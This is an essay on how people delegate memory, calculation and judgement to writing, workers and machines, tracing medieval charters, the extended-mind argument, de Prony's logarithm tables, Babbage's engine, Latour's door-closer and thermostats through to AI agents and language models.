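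Two centuries later Edward I's lawyers had reversed the order. In many of their cases against great landowners, they argued that only a specific statement in a charter could justify a privilege. Few charters were that specific, so the argument threatened almost every great landowner in the country. The government suspended the cases in the 1290s and conceded that possession "from time out of mind" was a legitimate claim, but the principle that property rights generally depend on writing survived.

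Reliance on documents also encouraged forgery. Earl Warenne supposedly showed Edward's judges a rusty sword as proof of his title. An owner could claim that such a sword covered whatever was in dispute, but a charter covered only what the scribe had written. When an old charter left out the point at issue, monks often wrote a new one that included it. Clanchy argues that they saw this as renewing the donor's gift, although their opponents called it forgery at the time.

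Parchment stored information as soon as a scribe wrote on it, but people still had to check documents and vouch for them. England took about two centuries to organise that work through seals, witnesses, archives and courts. The seal and the witnesses stood in for the absent author, whom Socrates called the father of the writing. People also had to interpret documents. Clanchy says that medieval monks would have thought it nonsensical to let documents speak for themselves, because they believed all writing needed someone to explain it.

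This history suggests that a technology can work well for a long time before people have good ways of deciding when to rely on it. But it covers only one country and is reconstructed from the documents that happened to survive, so we can't use it to estimate how long people generally take to trust a new kind of record.

### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The extended mind* that, contrary to the assumption so far, a written memory can be part of the mind of the person who wrote it. They imagine Inga, who hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and walks there too.

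Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, and that part of his belief was on paper, because the entry guided his actions just as Inga's memory guided hers. Their argument rests on a more general principle that if we would count a process as part of thinking when it happens in the head, we should also count it when it happens outside.

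They don't say the same of every piece of paper. Otto's case has four features that make it convincing:

- He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He automatically accepts what he finds there.
- He consciously accepted it at some point in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure about the fourth condition, past conscious acceptance, since people may pick up some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them. They think the Internet fails several of the conditions for most people. A chatbot's answer to a new question usually fails the fourth because the user has never considered that answer before, although a trusting user may all too easily meet the third, automatic acceptance.

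The main objection is that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and learns where the museum is when he looks it up. Clark and Chalmers reply that this explanation takes "one step too many". Nobody explains Inga's walk to 53rd Street by saying she believes only that her memory contains the address, because mentioning her memory adds nothing. Otto uses his notebook so constantly that mentioning it is just as redundant. They reply similarly to the complaint that Otto could lose the notebook or be unable to read it in the dark. Inga can't use her memory when she is asleep, and the test is whether the information is usually there when the person needs it.

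Later critics raised a different objection, arguing that thoughts have meaning without a reader, whereas ink has meaning only because people give it one. Otto's habit of consulting his notebook does not answer this objection, because the notebook still needs a reader however often he opens it. Whether the objection succeeds depends on whether a belief is whatever plays a certain role in guiding action, as Clark and Chalmers hold, or whether it must also have meaning without a reader.

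If Clark and Chalmers are right, it is misleading to say that Otto has handed his memory to something else, because the notebook has become part of him. Either way, Otto chose to write down the address, and he had already decided to see the exhibition when he looked it up. The notebook supplied a belief, and the desire came from him. Clark and Chalmers briefly mention a less clear case, a waiter who keeps track of what a regular customer likes. They suggest that he might hold some of the customer's beliefs about food and perhaps even some of the customer's desires. Unlike a notebook, a waiter can also recommend a dish the customer had never thought of ordering.

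### Do people forget what they save?

Psychologists have tested part of Thamus's prediction. In the best-known study, *Google Effects on Memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011), students typed trivia statements into a computer. Some expected the computer to save the statements and others expected it to erase them. When the students later tried to write down the statements from memory, those who expected erasure remembered more. In further experiments, students saw a message that the computer had saved a statement in one of six folders, with names such as "Facts" and "Items". Across the experiments, people who expected to have access later remembered less of the information itself and more about where to find it.

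Despite the paper's title, nothing in this result is specific to the Internet. The British Psychological Society's magazine pointed out that students might have done the same if they had written the statements in notebooks or told them to friends. This makes the finding more relevant to writing in general.

Sparrow and colleagues' paper also has a reputation for failing to replicate, but the failure concerns a different experiment, the first of the paper's four. Students answered easy or hard trivia questions, then named the colours of words on a screen while holding a six-digit number in mind. They were slower to name the colours of computer words such as "Google", especially after hard questions. The researchers concluded that hard questions made people think of the Internet.

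For the Social Sciences Replication Project, Camerer, Dreber Almenberg and colleagues repeated 21 experiments published in *Nature* and *Science*. They reported the results in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (2018). When a paper contained several studies, they repeated the first one with a significant result, which here was the colour-naming task. They tested 234 people and found no significant effect.

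Sparrow objected that the replication showed people the same words repeatedly, gave them a new number only once per block of words, and used computer terms that were current in 2006, when she ran the original study. The replicators had asked the original authors for materials and received none. Hesselmann then changed the design to meet these objections and tested 117 people in Germany (*No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, 2020). After hard questions, the 89 people in the main analysis took an average of 821 milliseconds to respond to computer words and 825 to respond to other words. The results were about five times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

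It therefore looks doubtful that a hard question makes people think of Google. But neither replication tested the finding that people remember less of what they expect a computer to keep, so it still stands, and later experiments with other tasks support it. In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021) had 172 people copy patterns, and varied how inconvenient it was to rely on the display instead of memory. When it was more inconvenient, people relied on the display less and performed worse on the copying task, but remembered the patterns more accurately in an unexpected test.

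Magen and Tomer-Offen (2025), in *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading*, examined which aspects of memory suffer when people save information externally. Participants first learned two lists of 20 unrelated words, which they could save and consult during the test. They then saved a third list, of 48 words in eight categories, but could not consult it during the test. The researchers had warned only half of them. Those who had expected to use the saved list had a weaker memory of both the individual words and how the words belonged together than those who had been warned.

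All these experiments measure memory for the particular things that people saved. Thamus made a broader claim, that memory itself weakens when people stop practising it. A shopper who forgets her list because she wrote it down may still have a good memory and may have used it for something else. To test Thamus's claim properly, researchers would have to follow people for years and compare those who rely on writing with similar people who don't. The second group would be very hard to find in a literate society.

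The philosopher Levy accepts in *Outsourcing Without Fear?* that some loss of this kind is real, and that people have probably become much worse at mental arithmetic since the calculator arrived, for example. But he points out that few of us would want to return to a society without writing, and suggests that the abilities most worth protecting are those useful in almost any situation. By that standard, it matters very little if the notebook's owner forgets a shopping list, but it would matter much more if she could no longer judge whether a note is still accurate, because she relies on that judgement every time she uses her notes.

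People can also gain a new ability from writing. Open for Debate gives the example of adding large numbers on paper. With enough practice, people can picture the page and do the addition in their heads. The post calls this "cognitive reloading" and argues that it is less likely with search engines and most apps, because users can't see the procedure and so have nothing to rehearse.

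## Labour and calculation

Adding large numbers on paper works because the method breaks one hard sum into several easy ones. Someone adding 4,738 and 2,596 only has to know that 8 and 6 make 14, write down the 4, carry the 1 and move to the next column. In the eighteenth century, employers began to break down whole trades in much the same way, so that each worker repeated a step that needed little judgement. Once a step was that simple, an engineer might be able to build a machine to do it.

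The best-known example is the pin workshop that opens Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). Smith thought that a man new to the trade could hardly make one pin a day, while ten people who each kept to one or two operations, such as cutting the wire or fixing on the heads, could make 48,000. The comparison exaggerates the gain from dividing the work, because a pin-maker who knew the whole trade would have made far more than a novice. Dividing the work also broke the craft into a list of separate movements.

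In *Marx's Economic Manuscripts of 1861-63*, Marx quotes the English mathematician Charles Babbage, who defined a machine as a set of simple tools joined together and driven by one source of power. Marx thought this definition was correct but incomplete, because the division of labour had first created those simple tools. On this view, employers had to reorganise people before machines could replace them. The history of weaving is consistent with this, since manufacturers gathered weavers under one roof and supervised them closely long before they had steam-driven looms.

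### The architect and the bee

In *Capital* (1867), Marx writes that a bee's wax cells would put many architects to shame, but that even the worst architect differs from the best bee because he imagines the building before he constructs it. Marx argues that human work begins with a purpose in the worker's mind, and that this purpose governs how he works.

The American writer Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, drew a gloomier conclusion from the same comparison in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). Nobody can take a bee's plan away from it, because the plan is instinct, but one person can conceive work for another to execute. Braverman argued that twentieth-century managers deliberately separated conception from execution. Frederick Taylor, the engineer who founded "scientific management", openly wanted to move the thinking from the shop floor to a planning office.

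One of Braverman's examples is the numerically controlled machine tool. A machinist used to read the drawing, decide on the order of the cuts and adjust the speed as he went. With numerical control, a programmer makes most of those decisions in an office and records them on tape, and the operator loads the metal and watches. The machine carries out the programmer's decisions but makes none itself, so the machinist, like Leroi-Gourhan's operator feeding wood into a parquet machine, loses discretion to another person.

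Critics replied that Braverman overstated how much skill workers had lost. He compared modern jobs with those of craftsmen, but most people in earlier centuries were farm labourers or servants. New machines also need programmers and fitters, so skill can increase in one job as it declines in another. In *Industry and Labour* (1977), Andrew Friedman described another management strategy, "responsible autonomy", in which managers let some workers make their own decisions instead of controlling them closely, because they get better work that way.

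These objections are strong against the claim that work in general becomes less skilled, but much weaker against the distinction between conception and execution. One person can conceive the work and another execute it whether or not average skill falls, and a job reduced to execution is easier to give to a machine.

### Logarithms made like pins

The same thing happened to arithmetic. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so astronomers and navigators relied on printed tables of them. During the French Revolution, the government divided the right angle into 100 parts instead of 90 degrees, which made the existing trigonometric tables useless. The job of replacing them went to the engineer Gaspard de Prony, who ran the Bureau du Cadastre, an office that surveyed land for taxation. He said that he had copied his approach from Smith.

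In his 1824 account, translated in *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, de Prony says he realised that he would not live long enough to finish his mathematical tables by the usual methods. He then came across *The Wealth of Nations* in a second-hand bookshop, opened it at the chapter on pins, and decided "to manufacture my logarithms as one manufactures pins". He divided the work among three groups.

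- Four or five leading mathematicians chose the formulas and calculated some fundamental numbers.
- Seven or eight experienced calculators turned the formulas into numbers and filled in the top line of each sheet.
- Seventy or eighty people filled in the other 99 lines by adding and subtracting. Each did 900 to 1,000 operations a day.

The third group had to know only how to add, subtract and write figures legibly. He says nearly all of them had no idea of the theory behind their work. Some had come to the workshop mainly because it was a safe place to wait out the Revolution. He estimated that at most one in a hundred of the roughly 2.3 million numbers in the finished tables came from the formulas, and the rest from the additions and subtractions.

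In de Prony's workshop, several people shared the role of Marx's architect. De Prony and his superiors had the purpose in mind, the mathematicians chose the means, and most of the people carrying out the work did neither.

### A table built by addition

The method of differences made the third group's work simple. With the cubes of the whole numbers, for example, subtracting each cube from the next gives the first differences. Subtracting each of those from the next gives the second differences, and doing so once more gives the third differences, which are always 6.

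| Number | Cube | First difference | Second difference | Third difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 12 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 19 | 18 | 6 |
| 3 | 27 | 37 | 24 | 6 |
| 4 | 64 | 61 | 30 | 6 |
| 5 | 125 | 91 | 36 | 6 |
| 6 | 216 | 127 | 42 | 6 |

A clerk who has the top line can produce the rest by addition, without multiplying or knowing what a cube is. Each new entry is the entry above it plus the entry to the right of that one. The second line is 1 + 7 = 8, then 7 + 12 = 19, then 12 + 6 = 18. The third is 8 + 19 = 27, then 19 + 18 = 37, then 18 + 6 = 24. If u(n) is the value in line n and Δ marks a difference, the rule is u(n+1) = u(n) + Δu(n), and the same rule applies to each column of differences.

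With logarithms, no column of differences becomes exactly constant. But if the steps are small enough, the higher differences hardly change over a short stretch of the table, and the clerk can treat them as fixed. The error slowly grows, so someone who knows more mathematics has to supply fresh starting values at regular intervals.

A slip also affects the lines that follow. Suppose a clerk adding 12 and 6 in the second line of the cubes writes 19 instead of 18, and does everything else correctly. The fourth cube comes out as 65 instead of 64, the fifth as 128 instead of 125, and the sixth as 222 instead of 216. The work therefore needs constant attention, though very little judgement.

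### Did the least trained do best?

De Prony reported that the sheets with the fewest errors came from the people with "the most limited intelligence", who led an almost automatic existence. He didn't explain why, but people who knew only how to add may have made fewer errors because they had no other method to try. Knowing the theory doesn't make additions more accurate, and it might tempt someone to take a short cut or let their mind wander.

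De Prony gave no figures for errors, and the archives cast doubt on much of his account. Peaucelle (2012), in *Un « éléphant blanc » en pleine Révolution française*, finds that eight mathematicians and fifteen calculators completed the first full computation in March 1795. The results contained so many mistakes, often a digit carried wrongly, that de Prony had everything calculated again. Checking and correcting lasted until February 1798. A longer version, *Le détail du calendrier de calcul des tables de Prony*, reports that the whole bureau's payroll, including map-makers, peaked at only 76 people in July 1795. De Prony's third group of seventy or eighty is therefore hard to believe, unless he was counting everyone who had ever worked on the tables.

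Some of the calculators were educated. Sixteen of those who worked on the second computation were geographers whom the bureau had chosen by national competition to map Paris. De Prony also claimed that his staff had produced a shorter set of tables in nine days without errors, but Peaucelle estimates that the work took about five weeks, and the surviving manuscript is full of corrections.

The claim that the least trained workers did best depends on the testimony of a man who had reasons to make his scheme look good. The division of labour did work in the end, since the mathematicians who examined the recalculated tables in 1801 praised their accuracy. Dividing the task into simple steps made it easy to carry out, but checking the results took more than three times as long as the first calculation and needed about twice as many people.

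The bureau's original task was also abandoned. Nobody knew how to work out the net income of each piece of land, which the tax required, and Peaucelle argues that de Prony drifted towards logarithms because his staff could produce them. De Prony, a subordinate, had changed the project's goal with no machine involved. The great tables remained in manuscript.

### Babbage's engine

Babbage, who was a political economist as well as a mathematician, thought that a machine could replace de Prony's third group. Daston (2018), in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*, describes how he used de Prony's project as his main proof that the division of labour works for mental as well as mechanical operations. His argument was partly that an employer who splits up a job can buy exactly as much skill as each part needs. It is wasteful to pay a man who can earn eight or ten shillings a day tempering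 needles to turn a wheel, which someone else will do for sixpence, or to pay a mathematician to do addition.

Babbage explained how a machine could do the additions by describing three clocks on a table. Each has one hand, a thousand divisions on its face, and a string that makes it strike the number its hand points to. Each stroke of the third clock moves the second clock's hand forward one division, and each stroke of the second does the same to the first. Someone sets the hands to 1, 3 and 2 and pulls the strings in order. The first clock strikes 1. The second strikes 3, which moves the first to 4. The third strikes 2, which moves the second to 5. On the next round, the first clock strikes 4 and the second moves it to 9. The first clock strikes the square numbers in order, which the clocks calculate by the method of differences.

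His Difference Engine was a far more elaborate version of this, and he wanted it to print as well as calculate. The Whipple Museum in Cambridge notes that errors could enter human calculators' tables during calculation, copying or typesetting. *Automatic Computation*, a study of Babbage's method, explains that he built typesetting into the design to remove human error from every stage. He also added devices to protect the results, because he didn't assume that a machine would be infallible. He was right to worry about printers, since Peaucelle counts 13 typographical errors in the 7,700 digits on the one surviving printed page of de Prony's natural sines.

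Babbage completed only part of the engine, and reliable calculating machines took much longer to arrive than his argument implied. The Arithmometer, which the French businessman Thomas de Colmar invented in 1820, was the first to be manufactured and sold successfully, but only about 500 had been sold by 1865. Insurance companies began to use it widely in the 1870s, and complained that it often broke down. Evidently, someone had to make a machine cheap and sturdy enough to be worth buying, as well as work out the steps of the calculation.

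### How calculation lost its standing

In the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, people told stories about the childhood arithmetic of Gauss and Ampère as early signs of their genius. By the end of the nineteenth century, experts regarded such feats as closer to dexterity than to creativity. The French psychologist Alfred Binet tested one calculating prodigy against cashiers from the Bon Marché department store. The best cashier beat him at multiplying small numbers, although the prodigy did better with longer numbers. Binet concluded that the prodigies' real gift was for memory and attention.

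Daston argues that calculation fell in status from an intellectual activity to a mechanical one between about 1800 and 1970. The change began before calculating machines became common, when de Prony and Babbage described the workers at the bottom of the scheme as mechanical. Once the machines were common, people generally concluded that at least some calculation had never needed intelligence, and few thought the machines were intelligent.

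The machines took over only part of the work of calculation, and people still had to organise it. Georges Bolle, who ran the accounts of a French railway, put the principle as "First organize, then mechanize." Daston's best evidence comes from the *Nautical Almanac*, the British navy's book of astronomical tables. Before it mechanised, its superintendent could tell one experienced man to "do the Moon Transit" and receive the finished copy four or five months later. By the early 1930s he was dividing the same job among six or seven people, who needed 100 to 120 different sets of instructions. Preparing the work for the machines and their operators took 20 to 30 per cent of the whole calculation.

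Daston calls the ability to do this "analytical intelligence" and traces it to de Prony's second group, who turned formulas into steps that other people could follow. Mechanising the arithmetic created demanding new work, which supports Braverman's critics to some extent, but that work went mostly to supervisors, which supports Braverman. The operators were largely women, whom employers hired because they could pay them less. Calculation may have lost prestige because of who did it as well as what it demanded.

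The operators still had to concentrate. A 1931 study of women operating calculating machines on the French railways found that one calculation took sixteen steps and that the operator had to check the machine constantly. Bolle wanted as much output as possible, but even he thought operators could punch cards for at most six and a half hours a day, and for only fourteen consecutive days each month. The machines did the sums, but the operators still did much of the checking and had very little say in anything else.

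### Calculators and arithmetic

With a pocket calculator, one person does the work of all the upper levels of de Prony's scheme, and the calculator does the arithmetic of the lowest level.

Guest (2025), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, argues that an adult who can already add loses none of that skill by using a calculator, whereas a child who can't yet add can use one to avoid learning. The claim about adults is probably too strong, because people get slower at things they stop practising, and Levy, as noted earlier, thinks that mental arithmetic has declined a great deal. Neither Guest nor Levy offers measurements. Researchers have tested the claim about children many times in schools.

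Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 research reports in *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education* (1986). Pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally kept their pencil-and-paper skills, and average pupils could improve them. The exception was the American fourth grade (ages nine to ten), where sustained calculator use appeared to hold back average pupils' basic skills. In a meta-analysis of 54 studies (2003), Aimee Ellington found that pupils' skills improved when calculators were part of both the teaching and the tests. Results were mixed when the tests excluded calculators, but she found no case in which calculators had hindered skill development.

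If pupils have calculators in the exam, their scores measure what a child and a calculator can do together and are weak evidence of what the child has learned. Deskilling has to be judged from the tests without calculators, which show no sign of general harm. The fourth-grade result could be a chance finding, since it was one exception among many grades and Ellington didn't find the same thing. But it fits Guest's argument, because children of that age are still learning the written methods that a calculator replaces. The studies compared classes of schoolchildren, so they can't settle whether adults get worse at arithmetic over decades.

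In *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods*, Engelhardt (2026), who teaches physics, points out that a slide rule gives the digits of an answer but not the position of the decimal point, so its users had to estimate the size of the result. Calculators removed that need, and users lost the practice. Engelhardt reads the meta-analyses as showing that calculators do no harm when teachers deliberately maintain the underlying number sense. Hembree and Dessart found roughly the same, except in the fourth grade. This suggests that the skill most at risk is the number sense that users need to check their answers.

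### Judgement without written rules

De Prony's clerks, the Difference Engine and the pocket calculator all depend on somebody having worked out the steps beforehand. This limits what people can hand over to them, because people can make many judgements that they cannot write out as steps. Most diners know a quiet restaurant when they sit down in one, but very few could list rules for identifying one from its photographs, reviews and opening hours.

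Developers of AI models get round this limit by training the models on a very large number of examples. The model has learned a pattern from what people have written about quiet and noisy places, so nobody has to define "quiet". If the pattern is good enough, a person can hand over the judgement without anyone first writing rules for it.

AI agents change which of de Prony's groups a machine can replace. Engelhardt compares a student directing an AI agent to the planners who directed human calculators, since both break down a problem and design the checks. This is true of a careful student, but the agents he describes can take a description in ordinary language and write, run and revise a simulation, which includes much of what the second group did. How much of the planning the student does depends on her instructions. A student who names the numerical method and asks the agent to verify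 that energy is conserved has made the main choices herself. If she asks it to "make the ball bounce right", the agent makes those choices, and she may never find out what they were.

Using AI for calculation also changes how results are checked. De Prony had every calculation done twice, a sensible precaution because two clerks working separately will rarely make the same slip. Engelhardt points out that agreement between two answers from the same AI model is much weaker evidence, since both are subject to the same biases. He recommends solving the problem by a different method, or first trying the program on a case with a known answer. Both checks require the user to know enough to choose the test.

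AI agents would differ much less from engines and calculators if they proved reliable only after their users had written the rules for them.

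## Devices that act by fixed rules

A pocket calculator does nothing until someone presses its keys. A door-closer or a thermostat keeps working when nobody is there, but it follows rules its designers set long before. AI agents also act unattended, so that alone can't distinguish them from older machines.

The best-known account of such devices is *Where Are the Missing Masses?* by the French sociologist Bruno Latour (1992). He argues that sociologists cannot fully explain orderly behaviour by social ties and morals alone, because they leave out the seat belts, doors and other objects that help produce it.

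### A door in Paris

Latour works out what an automatic door closer does by building up a door one part at a time. His example is a closer at La Villette in Paris that was out of order one freezing February day. Somebody had put up a handwritten notice saying that the "groom", as the French call the device, was on strike and begging people to keep the door closed.

Latour starts with the hinge. If a building had only walls, anyone who wanted to go in would have to knock a hole in one and then brick it up again. With a hinged door, they only have to push twice. Latour suggests listing the two jobs in side-by-side columns, because the difference between them is what the hinge contributes. His general test for what a device does is to imagine what people or other devices "would have to do were this character not present".

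Even with the hinge, visitors leave the door open and the heat escapes. The historians who worked there could train every visitor to close it or pay a porter to do it. With a porter they would have only one person to discipline, but he costs money and may fall asleep at his post even after two reliable months. Latour notes that they would have to keep supervising the porter, whereas a hinge only needs fitting once and oiling now and then.

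A strong spring can replace the porter, but it slams the door. Regular users learn to go through quickly and keep their distance from each other, while strangers get bloody noses. A hydraulic closer is gentler, because a piston stores some of the energy of the person opening the door and releases it slowly. Storing that energy takes a firm push, so Latour's grandmother and small nephews could not get in without help. The closer also gets in the way of furniture removers and anyone with their arms full.

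Latour says that people delegate work to the hinge, the porter, the spring and the piston. This use of "delegate" is much wider than the ordinary one. A hinge only makes a person's own task easier, which is offloading. A door closer carries out the porter's task but, unlike the porter, cannot choose to do it differently.

His test measures how much work a device saves, and it gives the same result for the porter and the closer. It becomes more informative if one also asks which of the imagined jobs involve a decision. Without a thermostat, somebody would have to sit by the boiler all night with a thermometer, but once she knew the target temperature she would have nothing left to decide. Without an AI agent, the woman planning Friday's dinner would have to search the listings, fill in the form, and decide what counts as quiet and whether a better menu justifies a longer journey.

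### What the device demands in return

Latour, following the sociologist Madeleine Akrich, uses "prescription" to mean the behaviour that a device imposes on its users. The spring prescribes speed and the hydraulic closer prescribes strength. In his view, a cruder device needs a more skilful user.

What a device demands of its users can exclude some people even if nobody intended it. The engineer who chose the door closer's piston presumably didn't mean to keep out grandmothers. A porter who saw one struggling would hold the door, even if nobody had told him to, because he understands what the door is for. The closer's designers could have allowed for her only by thinking of her in advance.

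Users can refuse a prescription, for instance by wedging the door open with a foot. Latour gives a longer example in which he decided one morning, in a bad mood, to drive without his seat belt. A red light flashed, an alarm sounded, and after twenty seconds he gave in. He then imagines that an engineer connects the ignition to a sensor in the belt, so that the car won't start until the driver has buckled up. In this imagined case, he has a mechanic disconnect the sensor, and the engineers respond with a belt that closes around the driver as he shuts the door, so he can avoid it only by driving with the door open.

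All these designs enforce the rule that the driver must wear a seat belt while the car is moving. The alarm leaves the driver a choice but makes driving without a belt unpleasant, while the later designs try to remove the choice. Latour concludes that people have delegated their values, duties and ethics to things, which they have long used to supply force.

"Values" is too strong a word for what the belt takes over, because it only enforces a duty that legislators had already decided on. The mechanism does not weigh safety against anything else, so a driver who moves her car two metres to free a trapped cyclist hears the same alarm as one who is joining a motorway. A police officer could distinguish the two cases. The speed bump, which Latour also discusses and which the French call a lying-down policeman, slows ambulances as much as joyriders.

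People sometimes choose a device because it lacks judgement. Drivers can't charm or bribe a speed bump into making an exception, and it affects rich and poor drivers alike. People who install one accept some wrong results in exchange for never having to argue about individual cases.

The seat belt also complicates the entry "person" under "setting the end" in the table of six cases. Latour wanted to drive without a belt, but the device served the purpose of lawmakers and engineers. The end still came from people, though not from the person using the machine.

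### How a thermostat corrects itself

The door-closer cannot detect whether the door has shut. If someone wedges the door open, the closer keeps pushing. A thermostat, like the hot-water tank that Gehlen described, works by feedback. It measures the result of its own operation and adjusts what it does next.

Feedback control has four elements. Suppose someone sets the target, T*, at 20°C. A sensor measures the actual temperature, T, as 19.2°C. The comparison is a subtraction, e = T* − T, which gives an error of 0.8 degrees. The correction follows a rule such as this:

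- If e is 0.5 or more, turn the heating on.
- If e is −0.5 or less, turn it off.
- Otherwise, leave it as it is.

The heating runs until the room reaches 20.5°C, then stays off until the room cools to 19.5°C. Without this gap, the boiler would switch on and off constantly around 20°C.

A timer that runs the boiler from six until eight needs no sensor, but it overheats the room on a mild evening and leaves it cold in a frost. A thermostat uses feedback from the room's temperature, so its designers don't need to know the weather, the number of guests or whether someone has opened a window. *Technik und Handeln*, an essay from the early 2000s by the German sociologists Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer, points out that in systems of this kind the result is fixed beforehand but the individual steps towards it are not. For example, nobody can say today when the heating will come on next Tuesday. Where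 the table lists "designers, in advance" as choosing the thermostat's means, it therefore means that they chose the rule and left the weather to determine the steps.

The thermostat does check its results, but only using its own sensor. If it is set to 20°C and the sensor reads two degrees too high, it will hold the room at about 18°C and register no error. If it hangs in a warm hall, the bedroom can be freezing while the reading matches the setting. It takes a person who feels cold, or a second thermometer, to find such mistakes.

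A thermostat's target temperature comes from outside its control loop. The thermostat can bring a room from 19.2 to 20 degrees, but its measurements don't show whether 20 is the right target, which depends on who lives there and what they can afford. Some newer thermostats lower the target when they detect that the house is empty, so the number no longer comes directly from a person. The saving that justifies the lower target is still the householder's aim, or the manufacturer's guess at that aim.

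### Could it have done otherwise?

Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer think Latour's vocabulary, which puts a hinge and a porter in the same category, is too coarse to describe modern machines. They also reject the traditional view that people act and machines merely function. Instead, they propose three levels of agency, adapted from the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who treated them as aspects of a single idea.

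On the lowest level of agency, to act is to cause a change, so a bank clerk and a cash machine both act when they count out notes. On the middle level, the actor could have done something else. If a customer changes her mind and asks for a smaller sum in small notes, the clerk can oblige, but the cash machine Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer describe carries on with its programme. On the highest level, people explain the actor's behaviour by intentions.

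Each level has degrees. The middle level ranges from selecting among a few options set in advance, as in a program's if-then rules, to generating new ones. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer put Latour's door-closer on the lowest level. By their definitions, a thermostat barely reaches the middle level, because it switches between two options as the room's temperature changes.

A thermostat could have acted otherwise only in the sense that it would have done so if the room had been colder. A bank clerk could also respond to a request that nobody had foreseen when the bank wrote its rules. Discretion requires something like the clerk's ability, which the thermostat lacks because it has only two options and a fixed condition for each.

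The distinction between a thermostat and an AI agent depends on whether anyone worked out beforehand what the machine should do in the case at hand. A thermostat's designer can say what it will do at any temperature before it leaves the factory. Nobody at an AI company decided that a request for somewhere quiet on Friday should lead to one particular restaurant, and the developers couldn't have found out that it would without running the program. An agent may still seem to have no more room to choose than the thermostat, because it is a program too, and its underlying model would in principle produce the same output given exactly the same input and random numbers. But the distinction doesn't depend on whether the machine's behaviour is determined.

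In a 2026 lecture, *Wie sich erlernte von designter Technik unterscheidet*, Schulz-Schaeffer contrasts technology that people design with technology that learns. He says that the essential functions of language models, the AI models trained on text that most AI agents use, were not designed with particular problems in view. Developers do, however, train models for particular kinds of work, such as programming, and block some uses, though the models are still very different from a device with one rule for one job. Schulz-Schaeffer also argues that people have to interact with these models strategically, and compares techniques for wording prompts with strategies that people use on one another. In Latour's terms, the model prescribes the skill of asking well to its users.

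Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer had already described software that chose which steps to take. Once it had a task, it searched databases, booked the cheapest trip and paid the bill, staying within its instructions without having each step specified in detail. Most of what the woman wants from her Friday dinner is harder to define than "cheapest", which a programmer can define in one line.

The highest of Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer's three levels is the most contentious. They say that people can interpret a chess program as if it had a will to win, without claiming that it has one, and that we also infer other people's intentions from outward signs. Programmers organise some software around beliefs, desires and intentions, so these words describe how it works as well as how observers talk about it. But calling part of a program a desire doesn't show that the program wants anything, and a programmer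 may have put the "desire" there. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer would answer that sociologists should study when people apply such language to machines and what follows from it. Schrape (2025), who distinguishes five levels in *Artificial Intelligence and Social Action*, similarly stresses that ideas of what counts as intelligent technology change along with society.

An AI agent easily reaches this highest level, because it will give a reason for its choice of restaurant if asked. The reason may sound sensible without describing how the program made the choice. Reaching the highest level is therefore weaker evidence of agency than it seems, and does not amount to agency in the thick sense, which requires intentions of one's own.

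### Salutes and greetings

In *The Shape of Actions*, the sociologist Collins and the philosopher Kusch (1998) examine how people delegate actions to machines. They sort the actions into two kinds, rather than sorting the people or machines that perform them.

A mimeomorphic action is one that people are content to do the same way each time the situation recurs, so anything that reproduces the movement reproduces the action. A polimorphic action has to vary with the social situation. Collins and Thorne (2026) illustrate the difference in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* with a salute and a greeting. A soldier can salute again by repeating the same movement, but someone who greets a colleague, a widow at a funeral and a stranger on a train in exactly the same words may seem to be joking, hostile or mad.

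Machines can take over mimeomorphic actions because these require only repetition. A door-closer can do this part of a porter's job very well. The porter also did polimorphic work, such as recognising that a man carrying a sofa needs the door held and a man running from a security guard doesn't. If employers care only about closing the door, thousands of porters could lose their jobs to a device that does only part of their work.

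Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer object that this division is too rigid, because it leaves nothing between following an algorithm and acting with full social understanding. But a machine's flexibility is separate from how much social understanding its task requires. A chess program finds moves that no programmer thought of, yet chess has fixed rules and needs no social understanding. An automatic birthday email has no flexibility, yet sending birthday greetings is a polimorphic action, because the usual message would be inappropriate the day after a death in the family.

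| | Level of agency (Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer) | Kind of action (Collins and Kusch) |
|---|---|---|
| Door-closer | Lowest: causes a change | Mimeomorphic: closing the door |
| Thermostat | Bottom of the middle level: two options, both written by designers | Mimeomorphic: keeping a temperature |
| AI agent | Well up the middle level; people also explain it by intentions | Both: submitting the form is mimeomorphic, choosing a place the guests will like is polimorphic |

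Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer assigned the door-closer's level themselves, and the other entries are based on the two schemes' definitions. The AI agent's entry in the last column is the most open to dispute. The agent clearly attempts a polimorphic action when it chooses the restaurant, but it may be succeeding by some means other than social understanding.

### What Collins says about language models

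In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Harry Collins (2024) recalls that programmers in the 1980s and 1990s interviewed experts and turned their answers into rules. The resulting programs couldn't recognise when it was legitimate to break a rule, and they went out of date as society changed. Collins thinks neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, come much closer to the way people are socialised, because they absorb the language people actually use.

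Collins thinks language models lack the first stage of socialisation. A small child learns to speak in a family whose members consistently call the same things by the same names, and Collins speculates that this is also how the child learns what truth is. A language model starts with the Internet, where every opinion is available. When Collins asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six books as his. One had the wrong title and date, one didn't seem to exist, and two were altered versions of other people's books.

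That was an early model, and Collins allows that later ones might acquire an equivalent of a child's first socialisation. He calls the corrections developers make after initial training a return to the old, rule-based AI. The comparison is not quite right, because in the method he describes, people rank the model's answers and the model learns from the rankings. This lets developers supply human judgement without first putting it into rules.

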